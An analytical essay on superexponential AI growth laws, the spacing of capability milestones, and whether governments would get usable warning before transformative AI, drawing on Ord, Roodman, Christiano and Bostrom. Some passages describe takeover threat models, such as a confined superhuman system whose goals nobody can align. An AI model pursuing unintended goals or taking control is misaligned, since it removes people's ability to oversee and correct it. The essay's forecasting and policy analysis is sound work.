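# Superexponential AI progress, the spacing of capability milestones, and early warning of transformative AI

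## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about when it will come, and few governments or companies will pay for drastic precautions against something that may be decades away. Much planning therefore relies on early warning. Planners name milestones, which are capability thresholds defined in advance, such as the full automation of coding. They watch for AI systems to pass these thresholds and plan to act when one does. A precursor milestone is one that people expect AI to pass before transformative AI arrives, and that could serve as a warning of it.

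Milestones can provide early warning only if they arrive far enough apart for governments to respond. If AI capabilities grow at an ever-increasing rate, milestones that look well separated may arrive within months of each other, and a government that waits for the first may still be drafting its response when AI reaches the last.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, support the watch-and-act plan. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they advise decision-makers to set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, such as an AI system completing multiweek software projects on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A trigger like the second can be reached quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Anthropic,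 the company that makes the Claude models, showing how much of its research and development work AI did while people supervised only at a high level. That share was 1% in March 2026 and had reached 26% by August. This measure differs slightly from RAND's, but the rise suggests that yearly reviews may be too infrequent.

Chan and colleagues worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would speed up progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. They argue that ordinary policymaking could not keep pace, so governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence comes in. This is still a watch-and-act strategy, but governments do most of the work before the signal arrives.

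The Astral Codex Ten post *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a moderate programme of keeping AI companies honest, funding research into the goals of AI systems, and deciding what to do next once the dangerous kind of AI is close enough to understand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI, does not expect a warning shot clear enough to justify waiting. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about a length of time, which can be analysed with arithmetic.

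### Usable warning

The gap is the calendar time between passing one milestone and passing the next. The detection lag runs from the passing of a milestone until those who must act know of it. The response time runs from that knowledge until an effective measure is in force. What remains is the usable warning:

usable warning = gap − detection lag − response time

Suppose AI fully automates coding, and transformative AI follows 12 months later. The responsible government learns of the automation after 4 months and needs another 18 to bring an effective law into force. The law then takes effect ten months after transformative AI arrives (12 − 4 − 18 = −10).

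Better monitoring alone would not be enough, because even with instant detection this government would respond six months late. With its four-month detection lag, it could respond just in time if it cut its response time to eight months or if the gap were 22 months. It could also choose an earlier precursor, and one that comes 30 months ahead would leave eight months to spare. But an earlier milestone is usually weaker evidence, and legislators tend to take longer to act on weak evidence, so a slower response may use up some of the extra time.

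The gap between milestones and the time needed to respond may not shrink at the same rate. If AI progress became three times as fast, the 12-month gap would shrink to four months, but the legislature would still need 18. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that the world would have to settle very large questions much faster than its institutions normally work. AI could also speed up some responses, though unevenly. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues note, attack and defence may both move at the speed of AI. But someone would still have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time, while the virus spreads by itself. The same milestone could therefore leave enough time to deal with one danger but not another.

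If officials assess AI progress once a year, a milestone reached just after one review can go unrecorded for nearly twelve months, which would use up the whole gap in the example. Sarma and colleagues therefore think annual assessments are too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

The length of the gap also depends on where it ends. It could end when transformative AI arrives, or at the last moment when a measure would still work, which may be earlier. The LessWrong essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* describes a case in which a superhuman system is confined, nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend, rivals will soon build their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the risk. AI might not take control for years, but it would already be too late to prevent it. If the last moment to act came three months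 before transformative AI in the earlier example, the usable warning would fall from −10 months to −13.

### Three kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time, the time the measure currently takes to double, stays constant. Superexponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential, because its percentage rate keeps rising and its doubling time keeps shrinking. In the series below, the exponential doubles every year, while the superexponential doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third, and so on. The last two columns give the time each series takes to grow from 4 to 16 and from 16 to 64. These milestones are arbitrary, and the times assume that the two faster series grow at a steady percentage rate within each year.

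| Growth | Level at yearly intervals | From 4 to 16 | From 16 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 12 years | 48 years |
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Superexponential | 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720 | about 13 months | about 11 months |

The superexponential gaps shrink only from 13 months to 11. "Superexponential" covers a wide range of curves. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives an extreme example, in which capabilities double every month, then every week, then every day. At the gentler end, the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that some growth outruns every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. So evidence that AI progress is superexponential would not by itself show that the milestones will bunch together, because that depends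 on the particular growth law.

Capability also has no natural unit, so the same series of AI systems can trace a straight line on one scale and a steep curve on another. The number of months between two milestones is the same on any scale, which is a good reason to argue about those gaps instead of the shapes of graphs.

### Where the question came from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good named no earlier milestone, so in his argument the first sign of the explosion is the machine that sets it off. Human safety then depends on the machine being "docile enough to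 tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, later used Good's paragraph as the starting point for a technical report on the economics of such an explosion. He had already debated its implications online with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. MIRI summarises the question they debated as whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". The exchange was published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a single system might race ahead of everyone else, in which case the outside world could see little until very late. Hanson doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. He expected progress to come from many contributors and show up across the economy, where people could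 watch it. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes, so uploading would have been the wrong precursor milestone to watch.

The terms for takeoff speed come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and its speed is how long that takes. In his classification, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives institutions time to adapt. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people can respond, but without much confidence that the response will suffice. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so only existing preparations can help: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Bostrom expressed the speed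 as the effort that goes into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Once the system itself supplies much of the effort, that effort grows as the system improves. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff, because it leaves more time for safety work, but should aim today's safety research at fast takeoffs. Much less safety work will get done if takeoff is fast, so each additional piece is worth more. In effect, they advise planning for the case in which usable warning is negative.

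Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, restated the gradual view in 2018. He argued that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already be transforming the world. He turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists this test alongside Bostrom's categories. A four-year doubling means average growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious. Past growth mostly fits the pattern Christiano predicts. AI Impacts found apparent exceptions, when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. However, estimates of world output in those millennia are rough, and none of the precedents involved software that helps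 to write its successor.

Christiano's test is also less reassuring as a warning than as a forecast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, another LessWrong essay, argues that AI may barely affect total output until it is close to transformative. In a toy example, if AI accounts for 1% of the economy and quadruples every year while everything else stays constant, total output grows by 3%, 12%, 42% and 118% in successive years. AI output grows exponentially at a steady rate, yet total output doubles in a single year before any four-year doubling is complete. Yudkowsky thinks growth could stay at about 5% a year right up to the catastrophe, in which case the test would give no warning.

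Even if Christiano is right, "slow" in his sense means a process of a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Christiano himself said that the world could easily fail to respond in that time unless it prepared beforehand. Instead of using these adjectives, Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. He conceded that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Davidson's interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so one person can consistently expect Davidson's to be long and Bostrom's to be short.

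### Date, continuity and spacing

People in this debate often conflate three questions: how soon transformative AI will come, whether progress towards it is continuous, and how close together the milestones fall. Usable warning depends directly on the third.

The date when transformative AI arrives doesn't determine how much warning comes before it. I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his error is not evidence about how quickly a second machine would follow the first. If transformative AI arrived in 2050, six months after the milestone that served as a warning, there would be less time to respond than if it arrived in 2030, three years after that milestone. A later date would still allow more preparation before any milestone is reached.

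Continuity is easy to confuse with the spacing of milestones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) judges, with low confidence, that AI which reaches human level would probably progress "relatively smoothly" to a weak form of superintelligence, but adds that an intelligence explosion, which nobody can rule out, might make the transition rapid. A smooth transition can also be rapid. CeSIA defines continuity by how surprising progress is, separately from its speed, and allows for takeoffs that are both continuous and fast.

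Suppose capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, then in 1.5, with no jumps. If AI reaches the precursor milestone at the end of the first doubling and becomes transformative at the end of the fourth, the gap is 10.5 months. Subtracting the same 4-month lag and 18-month response leaves −11.5 months of usable warning. On a discontinuous path, where AI jumps past the precursor overnight and then stalls for five years before becoming transformative, usable warning is 38 months. A jump defeats the plan only when it takes AI past both milestones at once, making the gap zero.

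CeSIA nonetheless expects a continuous takeoff to give more warning. This is right in one respect, because people can extrapolate a smooth trend and start to respond before a milestone is reached. How much that helps depends on whether they will act on a projection. In the first example, where the gap is 12 months and the response takes 18, the government would have to start work on its law six months before AI had automated coding.

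## How a growth law spaces milestones in time

To start work before a milestone arrives, a government needs an estimate of how long the next gap will be. That depends on how far apart the milestones lie in capability and on how fast capability rises at each level. A growth law describes the second of these. Many models of AI that speeds up AI research use this one:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is a measure of capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the returns exponent. When r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. When r is 2, a system that is twice as capable improves four times as fast, so the percentage growth rate doubles.

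### Doubling times and gaps

Each doubling of A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(r−1), so the next doubling takes 2^−(r−1) times as long as the last. At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, and at r = 2, half as long. When r > 1, the doubling time halves every 1/(r − 1) doublings, so at r = 1.2 it halves every five doublings.

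When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. If the current doubling takes D, then

time left = D + Dq + Dq² + … = D / (1 − q), where q = 2^−(r−1)

If the current doubling time is 12 months, the time left before the formula gives infinite capability is 24 months at r = 2 and about 93 months at r = 1.2. No real system will reach infinite capability, but the date is still useful because every finite milestone comes before it under the formula. The gap before the next milestone therefore cannot be longer than the time left, however advanced that milestone is.

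In the table below, each milestone requires eight times the capability of the one before, which is three doublings. The first doubling takes 12 months in every row, and all figures are in months.

| Returns exponent r | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Fourth gap | Start to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 41.6 | 63.1 | 95.6 | 144.9 | never |
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | never |
| 1.2 | 31.5 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 92.7 |
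| 1.5 | 26.5 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 21 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 24 |

The bottom three rows are all superexponential, but the fourth gap is nine months in one and about 30 hours in another. A planner therefore learns very little from a forecast of superexponential AI progress unless it includes the exponent.

The government in the earlier example needed 4 months to learn of a milestone and 18 to respond, or 22 in total. At r = 1, every gap leaves it 14 months to spare. At r = 1.2, the first gap leaves 9.5 months to spare, but the second is about a month too short and the fourth is 13 months too short. A government that coped well with the first gap would therefore have good reason to trust its procedures just as they became too slow. At r = 2, even the first gap is a month too short.

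Reacting to an earlier precursor helps much more when the exponent r is low. At r = 1.2, the government could prepare for the last milestone in the table by reacting to the one two steps earlier, which comes 22.8 months before it. At r = 2, that milestone comes only 11 days before the last one, so the government would have to react at the very start of the table. As a rough rule from the formula for the time left, a warning comes at least 22 months before the divergence only if the doubling time is still at least 11 months when r is 2, or just under 3 months when r is 1.2. These are minimums because the milestone that matters comes before the divergence.

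The time between milestones also depends on how far apart they are in capability. The table spaces them evenly, but nobody has shown that real ones are evenly spaced. Milestones can arrive close together simply because they are similar achievements. If the full automation of coding and the full automation of AI research were only half a doubling apart, they would arrive six months apart even under plain exponential growth with a 12-month doubling time.

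The exponent also determines how much later a milestone arrives if it is harder than expected. Suppose people expect a milestone to be one doubling away, and it turns out to be ten. At r = 1 it arrives after 120 months instead of 12. At r = 1.2 it takes about 70 months, and at r = 2 just under 24. If the exponent is high, transformative AI probably isn't much further off than it looks, even if it requires far more capability than expected, because at r = 2 the nine extra doublings add only about a year.

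Gaps can also shrink without superexponential growth. At the end of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that if automated research made AI progress ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of ordinary progress every year, but the curve would keep the same shape. Every gap would be a tenth as long, so the 36-month gaps in the exponential row would become 3.6 months, shorter than any gap in the row for r = 1.2. A planner who looked only for a bend in the curve could miss a speedup that had already made the response far too slow.

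### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

The power law is convenient, but there is no guarantee that AI research follows it. Ord lets the speed of improvement be any function of capability, dA/dt = f(A). A small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up the steps gives the gap between two milestones:

gap = ∫ dA / f(A), from the first milestone's level to the second's

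Growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, when this integral stays finite as the upper level goes to infinity. The function f must also stay positive at every level, or progress would stall. Superexponential growth requires only that f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, eventually rise above every fixed level, so it need not be singular. The two are easy to confuse because they coincide under a power law, where any r above 1 meets both conditions.

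Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is superexponential. But the time needed to reach A is the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A) plus a constant. This also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so capability does not reach infinity in finite time. The solution is doubly exponential, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

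Ord gives one way this law could arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers working on AI, and suppose that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from each other's work. Their total contribution then grows as A log A. Ord concedes that, if progress is perfectly continuous, only a narrow range of assumptions produces this law. Duplicated effort, or ideas that become harder to find, could easily push growth below it. But he thinks superexponential growth without a singularity becomes the normal case once the model includes generation time, which is how long it takes for an AI system to help build its successor.

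Whether growth is singular matters less for early warning than one might expect. The table below compares the hyperbola at r = 1.2 with a doubly exponential curve that starts at A = 8 and whose k is chosen so that its first doubling also takes 12 months. The milestones are again three doublings apart, and the gaps are in months.

| Growth law | 1st gap | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
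| kA^1.2 (reaches infinity) | 31.5 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| kA log A (never does) | 28.9 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

For the first three gaps, the curve that never reaches infinity gives less warning than the one that does. The two curves separate clearly only at the fifth gap, when capability is already more than 4,000 times its starting level. Ord reaches a similar conclusion more generally. Whether growth is singular depends on f at every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot settle the question unless one assumes a particular formula. Rising growth rates do not prove that growth is singular either. If a capability measure grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), which stays finite at all times. The milestones would still get closer together, with the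 first doubling taking 3.7 months and the fourth taking one month.

Other growth laws distribute the warning differently, even when capability still becomes infinite in finite time. Under dA/dt = e^A, capability lags behind every hyperbola until the last instant, when it catches up. Under dA/dt = A(log A)², it outgrows every hyperbola, but less of the rise happens right at the end. The first law would be much worse for anyone relying on a trend line, because slow growth would look reassuring until almost no time was left.

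Any real growth curve must also slow down at some point. Ord lists possible ceilings, from a shortage of training data to the physical limits of computing, and argues that a hyperbola can still be a good model of growth below the ceiling. The effect on milestones depends on how high the ceiling is. In the first table, the milestones lie at 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 times the starting capability. If progress stopped at 100 times, the third and fourth milestones would never arrive, and the extreme gaps at r = 2 would be irrelevant. A ceiling at a million times would be too high to prevent those gaps.

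### What Christiano's test detects

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. To see how gradual growth must be to pass this test, suppose that world output Y follows dY/dt = kY^r.

A four-year doubling ends when 4q/(1 − q) years remain before the divergence, and a one-year doubling begins when 1/(1 − q) years remain. For the first to end by the time the second begins, 4q must be at least 1, so q must be at least one quarter. Since q = 2^−(r−1), this means that r must be at most 3, and every such hyperbola counts as a slow takeoff.

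At r = 2, for example, output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months. The world passes Christiano's test with two years to spare, yet the formula reaches infinity four years after the four-year doubling ends. If later milestones were three doublings of output apart, the next three gaps would be 42 months, 5 months and 20 days. At r = 3, the borderline case, the one-year doubling begins as soon as the four-year doubling ends, and the formula reaches infinity 16 months later.

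An economy can also fail the test when AI grows at a steady exponential rate, as in the earlier toy economy where AI output quadrupled every year. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* does the same calculation with AI output that triples every year and can fully replace human work. Total output first doubles in one year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to the human level. Together with some growth in human output, that had already doubled the total, so this economy passes. Since an exponential can fail Christiano's test and a hyperbola can pass it, the test is a poor guide to whether later milestones will bunch together.

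The condition that r is at most 3 does not depend on the four years, and is the same for a 400-year doubling before a 100-year one. So although the historical record that AI Impacts compiled mostly fits Christiano's pattern, a hyperbola with a moderate exponent would have produced that record too. The record is therefore evidence against very sharp jumps but not evidence for constant gaps.

### The same progress on different scales

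The exponent r depends on how capability is measured as well as on the AI systems. Suppose one group of researchers measures capability as A and finds r = 2. A second group that uses B = A² will find an exponent of 1.5, because if B = A^p, the exponent becomes 1 + (r − 1)/p. The second group's estimate looks less alarming, but milestones that are three doublings apart on the first scale are six doublings apart on the second, and both groups will calculate the same dates. An exponent estimated on one measure therefore can't be used to date milestones located on another.

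Taking logarithms changes the shape of a growth curve more drastically. Ord discusses chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. The Elo scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. A doubly exponential curve becomes an ordinary exponential after one logarithm and a straight line after two. Someone could therefore accurately describe that progress as linear, exponential or superexponential, depending on the scale, but the fourth milestone would still arrive nine months after the third.

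A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If a quantity grows without limit as a certain date approaches, so does its logarithm. Ord therefore considers singular growth a more robust concept than superexponential growth, though some changes of scale do remove it. Suppose a system completes 90% of its tasks correctly and gains one percentage point a month. On average it makes one error in every 10 tasks at the start, one in 20 after five months and one in 100 after nine. After ten months it makes none, so the average number of tasks per error is infinite. That number follows an exact hyperbola with r = 2, even though accuracy has only risen at a constant rate from 90% to 100%.

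This matters for the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. Ord compares it to the average time between failures. It could in principle go to infinity while a system still lacked abilities that the tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning continually from experience. A time horizon heading towards infinity would be a sign that AI is about to master the kind of task being tested, but the shape of the curve cannot show how close that is to transformative AI.

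### Hyperbolas fitted to human history

Hyperbolic growth describes much of human population history well. The economist Michael Kremer studied population estimates going back a million years and found in 1993 that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive, which corresponds to r = 2. He proposed that more people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology then supports more people.

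Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a related model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. He included random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and estimated an exponent of r = 1.55 with a standard error of 0.05. At that exponent, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. *Does economic history point toward a singularity* considers a stricter hypothesis, that the growth rate was roughly proportional to output until the twentieth century, which again means r = 2. Roodman objected that this hypothesis was too precise about the exponent. The difference matters a lot for extrapolation, because after four doublings the doubling time has fallen to 22% of its original length at r = 1.55 and to 6% at r = 2.

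Roodman's less technical essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), explains that his model, taken literally, has world output reaching infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. The model puts the probability that output never explodes at about 1 in 10^69. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, though he does not believe output will become infinite.

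The dates are much less certain than the general shape. When Roodman ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE twenty times, output exploded before 3000 BCE in one run and had still not done so by 5000 CE in others, though the runs differed only in their random shocks. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was also higher than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it would have predicted. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Extrapolating from that doubling with an exponent of 1.55 and no shocks puts the divergence around 2060 instead of 2047.

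In a 2000 paper that Roodman reviews, Robin Hanson described the same history of world output as a sum of exponentials, each of which dominated until a faster one overtook it. On that view, milestones are evenly spaced within an era, and the spacing suddenly shortens when a new one begins. Hanson suggested that in the next era output might double every few days. Measuring a constant doubling time would not help a planner predict when that era would begin.

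One hyperbola has already reached its date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* in which they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two millennia. In the form given by *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), their formula was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

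This is a hyperbola with r very close to 2, and it reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years. The formula itself was serious, and it implied doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, 5 years by 2016 and 6 months by the end of 2025, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). Population has actually doubled less than one and a half times since 1960. By the middle of 2023 the formula gave about 54 billion people, while the real figure was 8.06 billion.

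Accounts of when the formula stopped fitting world population differ by decades, largely because they measure different things. According to Roodman, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. From about 1980 the formula required growth faster than that peak, which fits the judgement in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* that the divergence was evident from the late 1970s. But the historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), finds that the predicted totals stayed remarkably accurate until around 1993. The formula gave only 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, so actual growth had to be slower than predicted for years before the formula's total caught up. Someone watching the growth rate could have seen the change well over a decade before someone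 comparing totals with the forecast.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, puts the break later still. He refitted the curve with data up to 2023 and plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola with r = 2 into a straight line. The data follow such a line from about 1700 to 2000, on course to reach zero in 2030, and then bend away from it. Before 1700 growth was slower than this hyperbola, so von Foerster was wrong to apply one curve to two thousand years. Still, six decades of new data moved the date of the divergence by only about three years, and the law stopped holding even though its forecast had been that stable.

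The fit failed because one part of the feedback loop stopped working. Technology kept improving, but people chose to have fewer children as they became richer. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this possibility. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Kremer had already adjusted his own model for this, as a comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out. Economic output, which can grow without more children, has slowed much less than population.

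Yakovenko offers a more general reason why the curve had to bend. On a hyperbola with r = 2, the time in which population would multiply by about 2.7 at its current growth rate equals the time left before the divergence. Once that time falls below a human lifetime, people cannot be born and raise children fast enough to keep to the curve. His argument is an analogy from physics, and it explains less than the fall in birth rates does. But the same kind of limit applies to any feedback loop, since growth cannot keep accelerating once each cycle is as short as it can be.

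## What happens when progress comes in separate model generations

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. This growth follows a hyperbola with r = 2, which reaches infinite speed after four years, the sum of the doubling times (2 + 1 + ½ + …).

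Ord's example simplifies one from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started from a cost of computing that halved every four years. He expected the halving time to fall to two years once artificial computer scientists had as much capacity as the human ones. If people spend $10 million a year on machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community, his equations reach infinity about 11 years after such machines come to cost $100 million. At ten times that spending, it takes less than five years. Solomonoff thought the infinity only marked the point where the equations stop being valid. Computing had kept getting cheaper because engineers kept inventing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and nothing guaranteed that they would continue.

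A more immediate obstacle is that a faster chip speeds up research only after someone has designed, manufactured and installed it. In the simplified example, the eleventh doubling would have to take 17 hours. If a new generation of chips always takes at least six months, the doublings take 2, 1, ½, ½, ½ years and so on. After four years computers are 16 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and from then on their speed quadruples every year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

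### The step model and its theorem

Ord's second model builds this obstacle in. Capability stays level until a successor is ready and then jumps. After n trips round the loop it stands at A(n), and the nth trip takes a generation time T(n):

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

date of the nth jump = T(1) + T(2) + … + T(n)

Here f(A) is the improvement that a system of capability A contributes to its successor. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound as the jumps accumulate. The first condition is needed because otherwise only finitely many jumps, each of finite size, happen before any given date. When the total is finite, infinitely many jumps happen by a finite date, and they carry capability past every level unless it has a ceiling.

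A singularity requires generations to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Suppose the nth generation takes 12/n months, so the first five take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. Five years then covers about 83 generations and ten years covers more than 12,000, but the total time grows without limit. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take 24 months. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity, however much each generation adds. Ord gets the same result from a smooth model in which each improvement takes effect after a fixed delay, so the result does not depend on progress coming in jumps.

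Ord uses two extreme cases to show that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n of the original time and multiplies capability by 2^A, yet capability never reaches infinity at a finite date. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of the original time and adds only 1/n to capability, which is enough to reach infinity at a finite date.

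The first case is far worse for early warning, though. If both start at a capability of 1 with a first generation of one year, the first reaches 2 after 12 months, 8 after 18 months, 2,048 after 22 months, and a number with 620 digits after 25 months. The second reaches only about 70 after 50 years and takes just over a century to reach infinity.

### Several milestones in one generation

In a less extreme example, milestones can coincide even though every generation takes six months. Let f(A) = A², so that capability runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, with milestones at 8, 64 and 512.

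| Months from start | Capability | Milestones passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 6 | 2 | none |
| 12 | 6 | none |
| 18 | 42 | 8 |
| 24 | 1,806 | 64 and 512 |

The first two milestones are six months apart, and the last two arrive together. In the smooth version of this law, dA/dt = A² with time counted in generations, the gaps would be 20 days and two and a half days, and all three milestones would arrive earlier, within the first six months.

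The average doubling time falls from six months to about five weeks because the first generation contains one doubling and the fourth contains 5.4. A planner who tracked only doubling time would wrongly conclude that the companies were building models faster.

Gaps between milestones can therefore collapse in two ways. If generations get shorter, the gaps shrink towards zero, but each milestone can still have its own model, which people can test before the next one arrives. Faster detection and response help as long as some gap remains. If the jumps between generations get bigger, a single generation can pass several milestones, with no finished model between them to test. Neither can help in this case, so a government would have to act on an earlier milestone or require developers to take smaller steps.

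The second kind of collapse can happen even when capability grows at a constant exponential rate. If every generation multiplied capability by 64 and milestones lay a factor of eight apart, AI would pass two milestones with each generation. Half the time gaps between milestones would be zero, and the other half would be a full generation long.

Ord argues that bigger jumps per release would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports his comparison with cars and guns, where people met weaker versions first and learned from manageable damage. Five years of AI progress in one year could skip the failures that would otherwise have led to regulation. The argument is strongest when the intermediate systems never exist. If they exist but each is current for only a few weeks, people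 could still learn something from them, provided the harm happens quickly and someone traces it to the right cause. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but not likely.

### How long the loops take now

AI can improve AI through several loops, which run at very different speeds. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints the most advanced chips takes decades, while improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. A model can take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, starts from an existing model, so a company can repeat it without a new pretraining run.

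The fastest loops probably can't sustain an explosion alone. Ord expects a fixed model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold to run out of improvements soon. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as a "growth spurt", in which AI accelerates one part of the work until another part becomes the bottleneck. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, research can at most double its efficiency.

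The same reasoning applies to calendar time. If a generation takes nine months of research and then three months of training, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 months to 3.9. Speeding up the research further cannot bring the total below three months.

The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold each year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, at roughly nine months, because a company planning a longer run would do better to start later, with improved chips and algorithms. For its central estimate of this limit, 8.6 months, it assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. If algorithmic progress became ten times as fast, the same calculation would put the longest worthwhile run at about one month.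 Faster research would therefore give companies a reason to shorten their model generations.

Epoch AI finds that companies use most of their research and development computing power for work such as experiments, and only a small fraction for the final training run.

New models reach the public much more often than these durations suggest. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that held the record in turn between September 2024 and June 2026. New records came between 16 and 104 days apart, 53 days on average. The average interval fell from 65 days for the first six to 41 days for the last six, while the average gain in score fell slightly, from 2.3 points to 2.0. But no model had beaten the June record by 1 September, and the uncertainty in a single model's score is larger than the typical gain between records.

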